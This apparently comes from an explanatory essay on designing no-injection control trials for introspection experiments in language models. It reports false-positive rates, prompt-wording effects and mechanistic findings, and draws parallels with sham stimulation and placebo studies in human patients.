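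The same study found part of the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. Some components in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and an injection makes them less active. The researchers recorded the gates' values during injections and copied them into trials with no injection. The model then claimed to detect a thought on up to 25.1% of trials. So the model usually says "no" partly because the gates promote that answer, not just because it has nothing to report. Reducing their activity is enough to cause false positives. In the base model, injections reduce the activity of the most important gate much less.

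Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues produced an even larger effect in Gemma-3-27B by adding, at a late layer, a direction that favours "yes". At one strength, the false-positive rate reached 83%, and the supposed thoughts included "apple" and "happiness".

Refusal training separately affects how often a model reports an injection. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that causes it to refuse requests, and remove it. When Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma-3-27B, the gates kept working, but the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3% and the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The hit rate rose much more than the false-positive rate, so the refusals had mostly been suppressing correct reports.

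Training can weaken the habit of denial without causing many false positives. A further experiment used about 1,000 preference pairs to train each of five models to favour answers that affirm having internal states, or something that plays the same role. Hit rates rose in most cases and false positives stayed near zero. When the pairs instead favoured an emotional tone, false positives rose steeply. In a comparison of two versions of a model, a change in how the model speaks can therefore look like a change in what it detects.

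The low false-positive rate also depends partly on the character the model is playing. Gemma-3-27B gave no false positives in the normal chat format or when the researchers removed the role labels. It falsely reported injections when they recast the conversation as one between "Alice" and "Bob" or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, because a successful experiment suits a fictional story.

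For an ordinary chat model, then, a zero reflects a strong lean towards "no" as well as some ability to tell the trials apart. It makes the model's "yes" answers more believable, but not its "no" answers. Lederman and Mahowald examined injection trials on which their two models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on no-injection trials, and the late layers then lowered them again.

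### The words that models falsely report

A model that says it detects an injected thought usually has to name the thought. When there was no injection, the helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant". Its other answers included an umbrella, a carousel, a vacation and the colour blue, and Lindsey saw no clear pattern in them.

Later work at Anthropic suggests where such words come from. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant". They also used a tool that lists, at each point in the text, the words a model is disposed to produce then or later. "Elephant" was already among the top words at the comma after "If so" in the question. When the researchers injected a vector for a different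 word during the user's message, the model reported that word on most trials. The model seems to have a default word ready as it reads the question, and to produce it only if its answer begins with a claim of detection.

"Apple" may be a default of this kind in Qwen3-235B. Lederman and Mahowald found that the model gave it a probability of 97% when prompted with "Name a word", but only 2.4% with "Pick a random word". On the injection prompt with no injection, the probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer. A default can't fully explain the "apple" guesses, however, because "apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess on injection trials, and that model almost never produced it when asked to name a word.

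A model's default guesses make bad test words. If a model guesses "apple" whenever it claims to detect a thought, it will be right every time the experimenter injects "apple". Lindsey's 50 main test words include neither "apple" nor "elephant". The list that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used includes both, but they found no matches when they scored Gemma-3-27B's answers against unrelated words from the list, so lucky guesses probably contributed little.

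On no-injection trials, an experimenter can record both how often a model answers "yes" and which words it names, which shows its default words. If the model hardly ever answers "yes", starting the answer for it, as the Anthropic researchers did, will get it to name a word. Those trials have to be left out of the false-positive rate, because the experimenter wrote the claim that there was an injection.

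### Rates in other models

For several models, the table gives the count and the highest true rate compatible with it, using the same 95% bound as before. The prompts differ, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

| Model | Study | False positives | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey, tested in 2025 | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald, 2026 | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
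| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald, 2026 | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026 | 3 of 972 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026 | 0 of 151 | 2.0% |

DeepSeek-7B, a smaller and older model, did worse. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) tested it before training it to detect injections. It claimed to detect a thought on 4 of 60 no-injection trials (6.7%) and 3 of 240 injection trials. Seven claims are too few to show that injections made the model less likely to answer "yes", but there is no sign that it detected them. It mostly replied that an AI model cannot detect thoughts. The Stanford patients had almost the same false-positive rate, but real stimulation at that hospital produced reports far more often. After the training, DeepSeek-7B gave no false positives in 60 trials.

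Adding pictures to the experiment revealed false positives that would not have appeared with a single fixed prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a plain grey image in their injection trials, and both that image and pictures of single objects in their no-injection trials. For Gemma-3-27B, the choice of image made little difference with the standard prompt, and the model produced no false positives on a set of 108 ordinary photographs.

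InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 no-injection trials, all except the one with the grey image. It reported the thought "ripe" for a picture of an apple and "happy" for a dog. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, gave 28 false positives in 151 trials, again only on pictures of objects. These models may have interpreted the question as asking what the picture brought to mind. Such answers are reasonable, but they don't detect anything the experimenter did. The same confusion probably explains why one rewording of the prompt led Gemma-3-27B to report thoughts on 93% of these pictures.

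Testing InternVL3.5-8B on the grey image alone would have shown a hit rate of 8.7% and no false positives, which might have suggested a weak but trustworthy detector. The grey image also seems to have been used in only one of the 151 trials. Any claim about how a model behaves with a particular kind of input requires running no-injection trials with that kind of input.

The form of the answer also matters. In one test, Singh and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B that a third of trials would involve an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third nothing, and asked it to choose among the three. It labelled only 66.1% of the control trials correctly, calling 11.7% injections and 22.3% manipulated prompts. The model had been told to expect an intervention on two trials out of three, and the options did not include declining to answer, so either feature could have contributed to the errors.

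There appears to be no published false-positive rate for a frontier model released in 2026. The Anthropic experiment on Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, doesn't provide a false-positive rate because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves. Opus 4.1's rate of zero is a poor guide to its successors' rates, because the rate changes so much between versions of the same model.

### Choosing the trials

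The number of no-injection trials should depend on the smallest hit rate the experimenter wants to interpret. For a hit rate of 5%, the false-positive rate has to be well below 5%. An upper bound of 1% takes about 300 trials with no false positives, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Macar and colleagues used ten trials for each setting in one comparison of several models, which gives a bound of 26% if none is a false positive.

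When an open model has to start its answer with "yes" or "no", the experimenter can read the probability of "yes" directly from the model's output. This is much more precise than sampling answers and counting them, but the probability still applies only to that prompt.

Making half the trials no-injection trials is a sensible default. It gives a precise comparison for a given total and matches the share announced in Lindsey's prompt. If each trial is a separate conversation, the model can't discover the real share, so using a different one doesn't harm the answers. For every no-injection trial, Fonseca Rivera ran four injection trials, one at each of four strengths. This is reasonable because a trial without a vector has no strength or layer, so one set of no-injection trials can serve for all the settings. That set should be at least as large as the set of injection trials behind the headline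 result.

The order of trials matters less than it does with patients if each trial starts a new conversation, because the model has no lingering sensation and no memory of the last question. Randomizing the order is still worthwhile, because a bug might leave the vector switched on after an injection trial, or a company might update its model halfway through the experiment. If several trials share one conversation, random order is essential because the model can read its earlier answers. Those trials are also not independent, so the simple bound doesn't apply.

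Each no-injection trial should have the same wording, trial number, picture, answer format and sampling settings as an injection trial. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Lindsey used a temperature of 1 for his statistics and 0 for his example transcripts. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. A model that starts its answer with "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would start with "no" every time at 0, so 100 repeats of the same prompt would give no more information than one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also mostly avoided random sampling, but their trials differed because they varied the picture.

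Repeated samples of one prompt vary at a temperature of 1, but they still test only that prompt. It is best to vary the no-injection prompts in every way that the injection prompts vary, take several samples of each, and report the false positives for each prompt. With ten trial numbers and ten samples of each, a number like "Trial 30" would produce about ten false positives in 100 samples, all from the same prompt.

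## Deciding what to tell patients and volunteers

How often people report an effect on sham trials depends partly on what the experimenter told them beforehand. Researchers have measured the effect of belief alone by describing an intervention that never takes place, or by giving patients with a working brain stimulator different accounts of what it is about to do. Most people reported an effect in some of these studies, but in others a strong statement made no measurable difference.

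### A scanner that seemed to choose numbers

Jay Olson, a psychologist at McGill University, and his colleagues told 60 volunteers that a brain scanner could read their thoughts and influence them. The scanner was a mock one, of the kind imaging centres keep for rehearsals. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes how the team made the story believable with a realistic briefing, safety screening and calibration.

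In the mind-reading task, the volunteer lay in the scanner, thought of any two-digit number and pressed a button. The researcher appeared to copy the machine's guess onto a clipboard. The volunteer then said the number aloud, and the researcher turned the clipboard round to show the same number. The mind-influencing task had the same steps and the numbers matched again, but this time the researcher appeared to write down a number that the machine would put into the volunteer's mind.

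Olson's team have not explained the trick beyond citing an old book on stage mentalism. The Psychologist suggests that they used a "swami gimmick", a false thumb tip holding a sliver of pencil lead. The researcher only pretends to write at first, then writes the number with the thumb just after the volunteer says it. This works with any number, so the volunteers chose freely in both tasks.

The two tasks therefore differed only in whether volunteers were told that they or the machine chose the number. This is a much better comparison than one between a scanner session and an ordinary conversation, because lying in a scanner might itself make people feel less in control.

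Volunteers felt less control over their choice, and took longer to make it, when they believed the machine was influencing it. The same happened in a second experiment. In interviews, some volunteers from the second experiment said a number had "popped in", and others described a force or said their brain got stuck on one number. One described a voice "dragging me from the number that already exists in my mind".

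It's hard to know how much of this was a change in experience. People who have been told that a machine will influence them can easily guess what the researcher wants them to say about control. They are less likely to choose slowly out of politeness, but waiting for a number to arrive would also slow them down. The interviews are the best evidence that some people felt something odd, since a volunteer who was only being polite had no need to make up a story about hearing a voice.

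The researchers left out a few volunteers who doubted that the machine was influencing them. That is reasonable for measuring what belief does, but the results can't be used to estimate how many people such a story would affect. In Splinter's *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, Olson said that the volunteers were sceptical psychology students. They had watched the machine get their number right, so it was sensible to believe in it.

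### Headaches and unseen presences

A much simpler story can also lead people to report symptoms. Schweiger and Parducci (1981), in *Nocebo*, falsely told 34 college students that an electric current was passing through their heads, and more than two thirds reported a mild headache. It made no apparent difference whether the instructions emphasised that the current caused headaches or presented the session as a perceptual task with headache as a possible side effect.

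Some of those students might have reported a headache after any session spent paying attention to their heads, so the instructions probably don't account for the full two thirds. Others may have had no headache but reported one because it seemed to be expected. *Situational and psychophysiological factors in psychologically induced pain* (1991) examined this second possibility. Half of the people told that a sham stimulator could give them a headache reported pain, and a procedure meant to discourage deliberate deception did not significantly reduce the number. This suggests that most of them were not knowingly lying, though the procedure may have been too weak to deter lying.

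Suggestion may also explain why some people report mystical experiences when exposed to weak magnetic fields. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that fields with particular patterns could cause these experiences, and by some claims they made as many as 80% of people sense the presence of another being. The fields are about a million times weaker than those in ordinary transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held against the scalp to make neurons fire. *Sensed presence and mystical experiences are predicted by suggestibility* (Granqvist, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2005) compared the weak fields with a sham in a double-blind experiment on 89 people and found no effect of the fields, even among the most suggestible participants. Personality did predict the reports, as measured by a tendency to become absorbed in things, a "new age" way of life and signs of unusual temporal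 lobe activity.

These traits are indirect measures of suggestibility, and people who have them may be prone to strange experiences in any quiet room. Granqvist and Larsson (2006), in *Contribution of religiousness in the prediction and interpretation of mystical experiences*, treat the experiment as sensory deprivation, during which a minority of participants had mystical experiences that the field did not cause. They consider whether the setting brought religious ideas to mind in people who already held them. An experimenter can therefore suggest an effect through the room and the apparatus as well as the instructions.

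Persinger and Koren (2005) disputed the result in the same journal, in *A response to Granqvist et al*, and Larsson, Larhammar and colleagues (2005) answered them in *Reply to M.A. Persinger and S. A. Koren's response*. *Experimental facilitation of the sensed presence* (2006) then re-analysed 19 experiments and concluded that the specific pattern of the field predicts a sensed presence and suggestibility does not. If that is right, a replication could fail because it used the wrong pattern.

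That is possible, but pooling old experiments only helps if nobody in them could tell which field was on. A successful double-blind experiment in another laboratory, with the pattern fixed in advance, would be better evidence. In 2005, Granqvist and colleagues knew of no independent replication. An effect on close to 80% of people would also have been hard to miss in a sample of 89, so the original claim looks doubtful.

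### What Parkinson's patients know about their stimulators

Patients whose stimulators are known to work allow stronger tests of belief. In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and connect them to a pulse generator in the chest. A doctor can switch the current on or off from outside the body, so an experimenter can vary what the patient knows separately from what the stimulator is doing.

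Mercado, Constantoyannis and colleagues (2006), in *Expectation and the Placebo Effect in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, studied ten patients who had gone 12 hours without medication or stimulation. They tested each patient four times in random order, with the stimulator on or off and the patient either knowing its state or not. One investigator operated the stimulator. Another, who did not know its state, examined the patient 15 minutes later using a standard motor scale on which a higher score means worse symptoms.

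| | Stimulator off | Stimulator on | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient knows its state | 50.7 | 30.6 | 20.1 |
| Patient doesn't know | 47.6 | 34.5 | 13.1 |

Stimulation worked even when patients didn't know it was on. When they knew whether it was on or off, it appeared to help by 7 points more, about 35% of the full improvement. Mercado and colleagues call this 35% the placebo effect, but the name fits only part of it. Patients scored 3.9 points better when they knew the stimulator was on, and 3.1 points worse when they knew it was off. The second change is a nocebo effect, a worsening caused by expecting something bad.

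The 7-point estimate is also very uncertain. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so a 95% confidence interval would run from barely above zero to about 14 points. The true figure could be larger if patients who weren't meant to know whether the stimulator was on worked it out from their symptoms, because stimulation usually eases tremor in under a minute.

This experiment compares knowing with not knowing, and nobody told the patients anything false. Other researchers have misled patients about what the stimulator would do. *Role of expectations in clinical outcomes after deep brain stimulation* (Mameli, Zirone and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from 2002 in which Pollo and colleagues cut the current to 20% of its usual strength in seven patients. In one condition they truthfully warned the patients that their movement would get worse. In the other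 they told them to expect no change, and after half an hour at the low current the patients' hands moved faster than after the warning. The same happened when the team raised the current to 40% and, in the misleading condition, promised a big improvement.

Keitel, Ferrea and colleagues (2013) used larger groups and got weaker results in *Expectation Modulates the Effect of Deep Brain Stimulation*. They switched off the stimulators of 24 patients whose main symptom was tremor. A doctor then told each patient that the new settings would greatly improve their movement, make it much worse or have no effect on it, and switched the stimulator back on at its usual settings. Each patient heard all three statements on a day with medication and again on a day without.

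The statements had no significant effect on tremor across the group. Without medication, average tremor was lower after the warning (1.60 in arbitrary units) than after the statement that nothing would change (1.88). Keitel and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that, in sessions with medication, 8 of 20 patients trembled at least 10% less after the promise of improvement than after the statement that nothing would change, and 5 trembled at least 10% more after the warning.

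This is weak evidence that some patients respond to suggestion. Tremor fluctuates, and two 30-second recordings from the same person can easily differ by 10% under the same instructions. Repeating the no-effect statement in another session would show how many "responders" appear by chance. The apparent responders did not differ significantly from the other patients in how much improvement or worsening they expected, which also counts against expectation as the cause.

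In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Mameli and colleagues also review, 24 patients without medication did move an arm faster after the promise than after the warning (p = 0.005), though neither speed differed significantly from the speed after the no-effect statement. The patients with tremor showed no such difference on a similar task. These four experiments tested only 65 patients in total. Three found that what patients know or believe can change how they move, but none precisely estimates how much.

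### Belief after sham surgery

A trial of brain surgery led to much larger claims about the effects of belief. *Transplantation of embryonic dopamine neurons for severe Parkinson's disease* (2001) randomly assigned 40 patients to receive transplanted nerve cells or sham surgery. For a year, neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each patient had received. In *Effects of Perceived Treatment on Quality of Life and Medical Outcomes*, McRae and colleagues (2004) grouped patients from that trial by the operation they thought they had received. In every comparison that showed a difference, those who thought they had received the transplant reported better scores. Ratings by medical staff who did not know which operation the patients had received showed a similar pattern.

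McRae and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect was very strong, but their results would look much the same if belief had done nothing. Although the trial assigned the surgery at random, it did not randomize patients' beliefs about which surgery they had received. A patient who happened to be doing well would have good reason to think the operation was real, and one who was getting worse would suspect a sham. The staff's ratings don't remove this problem, because staff would also give better scores to the patients who were doing well.

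Asking patients for their guess soon after surgery, before the transplanted cells could have had much effect, would help. If that guess predicted later improvement, the improvement could not have caused the guess, although a cheerful temperament might still have caused both. In Mercado's experiment, the investigators decided what each patient knew, so its estimate of 7 points, though imprecise, is better evidence of the effect of belief than the consistent differences in the surgical trial.

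### Belief, movement and reports

A person can change some of these measures more easily than others. Anyone can say "yes" to a question about a headache. Someone who expects to do well may try harder on a movement test, and a disheartened patient may give up early. Tremor at rest is difficult to reduce by trying. This may be why hand speed changed with what Pollo's team said, while tremor did not change reliably in Keitel's later experiment.

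Mercado and colleagues' data do not clearly support their suggestion that expectation mainly affected slowness of movement. The p-values were 0.059 for slowness, 0.10 for rigidity and 0.23 for tremor. Ten patients are too few to show that these symptoms respond differently.

Effort may not be the whole explanation either, because Parkinson's disease involves a loss of dopamine and expecting a benefit can cause the brain to release some. According to Health Imaging's *PET uncovers expectation of therapeutic benefit*, Sarah Lidstone and colleagues studied 35 patients and found that a placebo was more likely to produce a chemical response in the brain when patients believed they had higher odds of receiving an active drug. Belief may therefore improve movement by releasing the dopamine these patients lack. If so, Parkinson's disease would be a poor guide to what belief does in people with other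 conditions.

The changes after sham stimulation are modest even in Parkinson's disease. Reyhanli, Ortega-Márquez and colleagues (2026) combined 17 trials of stimulation through the scalp, covering 654 patients, in *Reconsidering Placebo Effects in Neuromodulation for Parkinson's Disease*. Scores on the motor examination improved by 0.26 standard deviations after sham treatment and by 1.08 after real treatment. Belief accounts for only part of the 0.26 improvement, because people often join trials when their symptoms are worse than usual and would have improved somewhat anyway.

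In *Examining the Interactions Between Expectations and tDCS Effects* (2019), Rabipour, Vidjen and colleagues found no clear effect of belief on movement in healthy people. They told some of 121 young adults that they would receive a type of stimulation known to improve performance, and told the others that it had no known benefits. About half of each group then received a weak current through the scalp, and the rest received a sham. The statements changed what people expected, but not how fast they placed pegs in a board or how they rated the experience. The study could have missed small effects, and the same researchers had earlier found that high expectations seemed to strengthen the effect of stimulation on mental tasks.

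People's descriptions of themselves can change while their behaviour stays the same. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson and Cyr (2022) convinced 59 people that a sham machine could detect their deep-seated attitudes, then gave them random feedback about their views on charity. About 80% offered reasons why the feedback was true. Participants' stated attitudes moved towards the feedback, but their donations did not. Researchers whose stimulation studies rely on descriptions need to be especially careful about what they tell participants.

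### Why patients rarely respond to shams during mapping

Two thirds of students reported a headache from a nonexistent current. In Fox and Parvizi's study, only a quarter of patients gave any false reports, and only 6.9% of sham trials produced one.

Some of the difference comes from what counts as a report. The students could report a mild headache, which people often have anyway. Mapping patients have only a few seconds to notice something that wasn't there before. Olson's volunteers and the Parkinson's patients were scored on a scale, so a slight shift in many people could show up in the average. If a mapping patient's expectations shift too little to produce a "yes", nobody will know. A low rate of false reports therefore doesn't prove that the patients had no expectations.

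Schweiger and Parducci's students also knew which symptom to look for, while a mapping patient is asked only "Did you notice anything?" An open question is less likely to suggest a particular answer, though patients can still get ideas from earlier stimulations.

Patients have no particular reason to expect an effect on any one trial, even though few settings are more convincing than a hospital room in which a doctor passes current between electrodes inside the patient's head. Patients report nothing at most sites, so "nothing" soon becomes an ordinary answer. Olson's volunteers had the opposite experience, because the clipboard seemed to prove every time that the machine had worked.

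Mapping patients can also compare a sham with real effects they felt a few minutes earlier. Braga, Barbiani and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Role of Expectation and Beliefs* that expectation biases perception most when the incoming signal is weak or ambiguous. Someone who has just smelled something distinct may be quicker to dismiss a faint sensation. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 1991 headache experiment, a group that first experienced real pain as a point of reference reported about as much pain from the sham stimulator as the others did. Real effects also teach people what to expect. Mercado and colleagues think long experience with a helpful stimulator may have strengthened their patients' expectations.

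All these explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which matters most. An experimenter could find out by giving healthy volunteers sham scalp stimulation and randomly varying one thing at a time. For example, the experimenter might tell half the volunteers that headaches are common and ask the other half only to mention anything they notice.

### Wording the instructions

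Neutral instructions should not predict what will happen. Keitel and colleagues treated the statement that stimulation would have no effect as neutral, but it is bad news to a patient whose stimulator normally controls their tremor. If tremor had increased after that statement, the promise of improvement would have looked more effective by comparison than it was. It would be better to tell such a patient that the doctor is going to try a setting and wants to see how they move.

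In a mapping session, the examiner could say, "On some trials I'll stimulate and on others I won't. Many stimulations do nothing you would notice. Tell me about any change, or just say 'nothing'." This wording gives patients permission to report nothing and doesn't name a sensation. It also lets the examiner obtain consent for sham trials without revealing which ones they are.

Side effects are harder to handle because researchers must warn people about real risks. In Schweiger and Parducci's experiment, a passing mention of headache was about as suggestive as a strong one, so a mention in a consent form may also be suggestive. People in the real and sham conditions should get the same warning, and the experimenter should avoid repeating it just before the trials. A questionnaire can also include a few symptoms that the stimulation is very unlikely to cause. Someone who ticks those too is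 probably reporting everything on the list.

Patients also need some idea of how many trials are real, but what the examiner tells them can shift their response criterion. A patient who isn't sure has good reason to answer "yes" if told that nine out of ten trials are real, and "no" if told that only one in ten is.

Which shift is preferable depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding what tissue to spare may prefer some false reports to missing a real effect, because the patient could lose an ability if one is missed. A researcher who wants to know whether stimulation at some site causes a strange experience should prefer missing some real effects to accepting false reports. Either way, the examiner should state the true odds of a sham, because a patient who hears that half the trials are shams and then feels an effect on nearly all of them will stop believing the examiner. The published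 account should include the stated odds.

Examiners ask an open question first in mapping, and this would suit other studies too. Olson's question about control was reasonable for comparing two groups of answers, but it also revealed what the study was about. Asking "What was that like?" first would show how many people mention control without prompting. When an examiner needs to ask a specific question, such as whether a hand tingled, they should also ask it after sham trials.

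Reyhanli and colleagues recommend using neutral scripts, telling participants that the outcome is uncertain, and measuring what they expect. Keitel's patients rated their expectations from −5 (strong worsening) to +5 (strong improvement) immediately after hearing each statement. These ratings show whether a statement changed expectations, which it must do to test the effect of expectations. But asking people to predict an improvement may lead them to look for one. An experimenter can check for this by asking only half of the participants and comparing their later reports with those of the other half.

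### Crossing belief with stimulation

Neutral instructions keep expectation as steady as possible. To measure the effect of expectation, an experimenter has to vary it. The most complete way is to tell some people that the current is on and others that it is off, and to turn it on for half of each group.

| | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|
| Told it is on | Current and belief together | Belief alone |
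| Told it is off | Current alone | Neither |

The effect of the current is the difference between the columns, measured separately in each row. If the two differences are equal, belief adds the same amount whether or not current flows, and subtracting sham reports from real ones removes that amount completely. If they differ, the instructions change how much the current appears to do, and the experimenter would need to state which instructions the result applies to. Mercado's experiment suggests that the differences can be unequal, although its rows compared knowing with not knowing.

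Rabipour and colleagues used a version of this design, but told people only that the stimulation was beneficial or had no known benefit, so everyone could believe they were receiving it. Telling people that a real current is off is harder, because anyone who feels it will know that the statement is false and may distrust everything else they are told. The design works best with a current that people cannot feel, or whose effects come on slowly.

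It also requires lying to some people. The doctors misled Keitel's patients about the effect of settings they already used every day, and the patients could return to normal treatment within minutes. Lying during surgical mapping would be much harder to justify, because the patient's answers help the surgeon decide which tissue to remove.

Researchers can sometimes withhold information instead of lying. *Justice for Placebo* describes a study in which 42 patients in pain after chest surgery received the same morphine infusions, but only some knew when the infusion began. An hour later, those who knew reported less pain than the others. After the infusions stopped, 14 of the patients who knew had asked for more morphine by the tenth hour, compared with 6 of those who did not. Researchers could do something similar with an implanted stimulator if patients agreed in advance that the settings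 might change without notice.

Experimenters can also vary the odds without deceiving volunteers. They truthfully tell each volunteer that 80% of the trials are real in one block of 50 and that 20% are real in another. Each volunteer then completes 10 shams while expecting current and 40 while expecting none. Twenty volunteers would complete 200 shams in the first condition and 800 in the second, enough to detect a rise in false reports from 5% to 15%. Such a rise would show that expectation changed the answers, though some volunteers may only have become more willing to say "yes" when unsure.

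## Deciding what to tell a model

Telling a model that a researcher may inject a thought suggests an answer, just as telling volunteers about an electric current does. It also tells the model what to look for. The announcement could therefore make the model say "yes" more often, make it better at distinguishing injection trials from no-injection trials, or both. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to compare hit rates and false-positive rates with and without the announcement.

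### Asking without an announcement

Lindsey tried asking "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which doesn't mention injection. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% of 50 trials with one. If both rates come from 50 trials, the true difference could be from about 4 to 40 percentage points, so the injection probably affected the answers. But only two of the 50 answers given under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. The model described concert halls and amphitheatres after Lindsey injected "amphitheaters", and mentioned something happening with memory after he injected "memories".

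With the full announcement, the same model detected and named the concept on about 20% of injection trials and gave no false positives in 100 control trials. The announcement probably does help the model detect injections, as Lindsey concludes, because it produced about five times as many correct reports as the neutral question and fewer false ones. Suggestion alone should have increased the number of false reports.

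The size of the benefit is much less certain. Only the announcement comes with a request to name the thought, so a model that noticed the concept when asked the neutral question but didn't volunteer its name would have counted as a failure. "Unusual" is also vaguer than "an injected thought". A chatbot might reasonably find it unusual to be asked about its experiences, which could explain some of the "yes" answers without an injection. A better comparison would keep the question the same and add or remove only the explanation before it.

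Lindsey also asked "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" while injecting a concept throughout the text. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the concept significantly more often than the other models. He considers this weaker evidence, because an injection that pushes a model to talk about dust will make it mention dust when asked what it is thinking about, whether or not it has noticed anything odd. These questions are more useful for checking that an injection affects what the model talks about.

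### Changing one announcement into another

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested seven prompt wordings on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, with the same injections each time. One wording omitted the announcement and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Both models had more false positives and fewer hits with this wording than with the standard announcement, which agrees with Lindsey's result on Opus 4.1.

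Another wording told the models more than usual, describing injections as strong associations and as something "on the tip of your tongue". It also raised false positives and lowered hits, probably because language models ordinarily have strong associations, so the description fits many trials without an injection. Examiners avoid naming a sensation to patients for a similar reason.

Making the announcement more cautious did little harm. The researchers told the models that only 20% of trials would contain an injection, when the true share was 50%, and asked them to be conservative. The models still detected a moderate share of the injections. They gave no false positives, but there were none with the standard wording either, so this experiment couldn't show whether caution reduces them. Adding the same caution to the question about anything unusual would be more informative, because that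 question does produce false positives.

When the researchers required answers in the rigid format "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma-3-27B detected fewer injections, but the larger Qwen model did not. Experimenters who use a fixed format to make scoring easier should therefore check it against free-form answers first.

Two further wordings tested whether models say "yes" just so they can talk about the injected concept. One invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The other rewarded detection but penalised the mention of any concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, without false positives. Lindsey had tried the first approach on Opus 4.1, which succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual 20%.

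### Four framings and six documents

The largest comparison of prompts so far is by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming. They inject only during the first message and a fixed reply, which is a pair of brackets, and stop before the question. The injection can still affect the answer because the model stores results from the earlier text and uses them when processing later text. The researchers begin the answer with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes". Their percentages are therefore average probabilities over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, not counts of replies.

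They described the intervention in four ways, which they call framings:

- The accurate framing said that they inject concepts into the model's activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.
- The inaccurate framing said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights (trained it further) to favour some concept, and asked whether it detected this.
- The vague framing said that they do something, which they would not reveal, to make a concept more salient. The question was whether some concept seemed particularly salient right now.
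- The poetic framing spoke of concepts that echo and reverberate, and asked whether anything was echoing.

They combined each framing with each of six background conditions, making 24 prompts. The pro-introspection document told the model that it is wrong to think it can't introspect, explained how its earlier internal states remain available to later processing, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other conditions help show which of the document's features matter.

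| Alternative to the pro-introspection document | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| No document | The total effect of adding the document |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | The effect of its content, apart from its length |
| Cheerful text about gardening | The effect of its subject, apart from its encouraging tone |
| History of introspection in human psychology | The effect of its claims about AI, apart from the general topic |
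| Poetic text about salience and attention | The effect of its explanation, apart from the idea that some things stand out |

The gardening text is a particularly good control because it opens with the same pattern, denying that the reader is unable to grow vegetables on a small balcony. If the model merely became more agreeable after reading that something supposedly impossible can be done, this text should have worked too.

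### When encouragement helps

With the accurate framing and no document, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An experimenter who sampled a few hundred answers would probably have concluded that the model detected nothing. Adding the pro-introspection document raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The document made "yes" more likely when nothing had happened, but by less than one percentage point. If it had only lowered the response criterion, both figures would have risen and stayed close together. The large gap between them means that the model's answers distinguished the two conditions much better with the document than without it.

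The controls suggest that neither length nor tone explains this. The researchers score each prompt by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probability of "yes" when there is an injection and the probability of "no" when there isn't. Answers unrelated to whether there was an injection score 50%. With the accurate framing, balanced accuracy reached 70% with the pro-introspection document and no more than 57% with any other document.

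The document may also have helped the model carry information about which concept had been injected. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured which answer the model leaned toward two layers before the end, because the final layers weaken that leaning. It contained 0.61 bits of information about the true concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it. A model that was always right would reach 3.17 bits. A greater tendency to say "yes" can't explain this improvement, because the model was choosing among numbers.

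The improvement was very uneven across concepts, though. With the document, the model leaned strongly towards the right answer after injections of "programming" and "truth", but those two concepts were also its most common wrong answers. It hardly ever chose "cats" or "bread". A list with different concepts might have given a much higher or lower score.

It is less clear what changed inside the model when detection improved. As in larger models, the last few layers often reversed an earlier leaning towards "yes", so the document may have worked partly by weakening the model's tendency to deny injections. The answers would then become more accurate even though the model had gathered no more evidence. This distinction matters to anyone studying how the model detects injections, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to use the answers.

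### When encouragement misleads

The poetic document, by contrast, raised the probability of "yes" to 47% with no injection under the accurate framing, and an injection made "yes" less likely. Its advice to trust whatever stands out may be enough to lead the model to report that something does. Without no-injection trials, an experimenter using this document might have mistaken the effect of suggestion for an ability to detect injections.

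With the accurate framing and no document, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 75.2%, much better than the smaller Qwen model's. Adding the pro-introspection document lowered it to 37.9%, largely because the probability of "yes" without an injection reached 97%. These figures imply that the probability of "yes" with an injection was about 73%, so the model was less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't.

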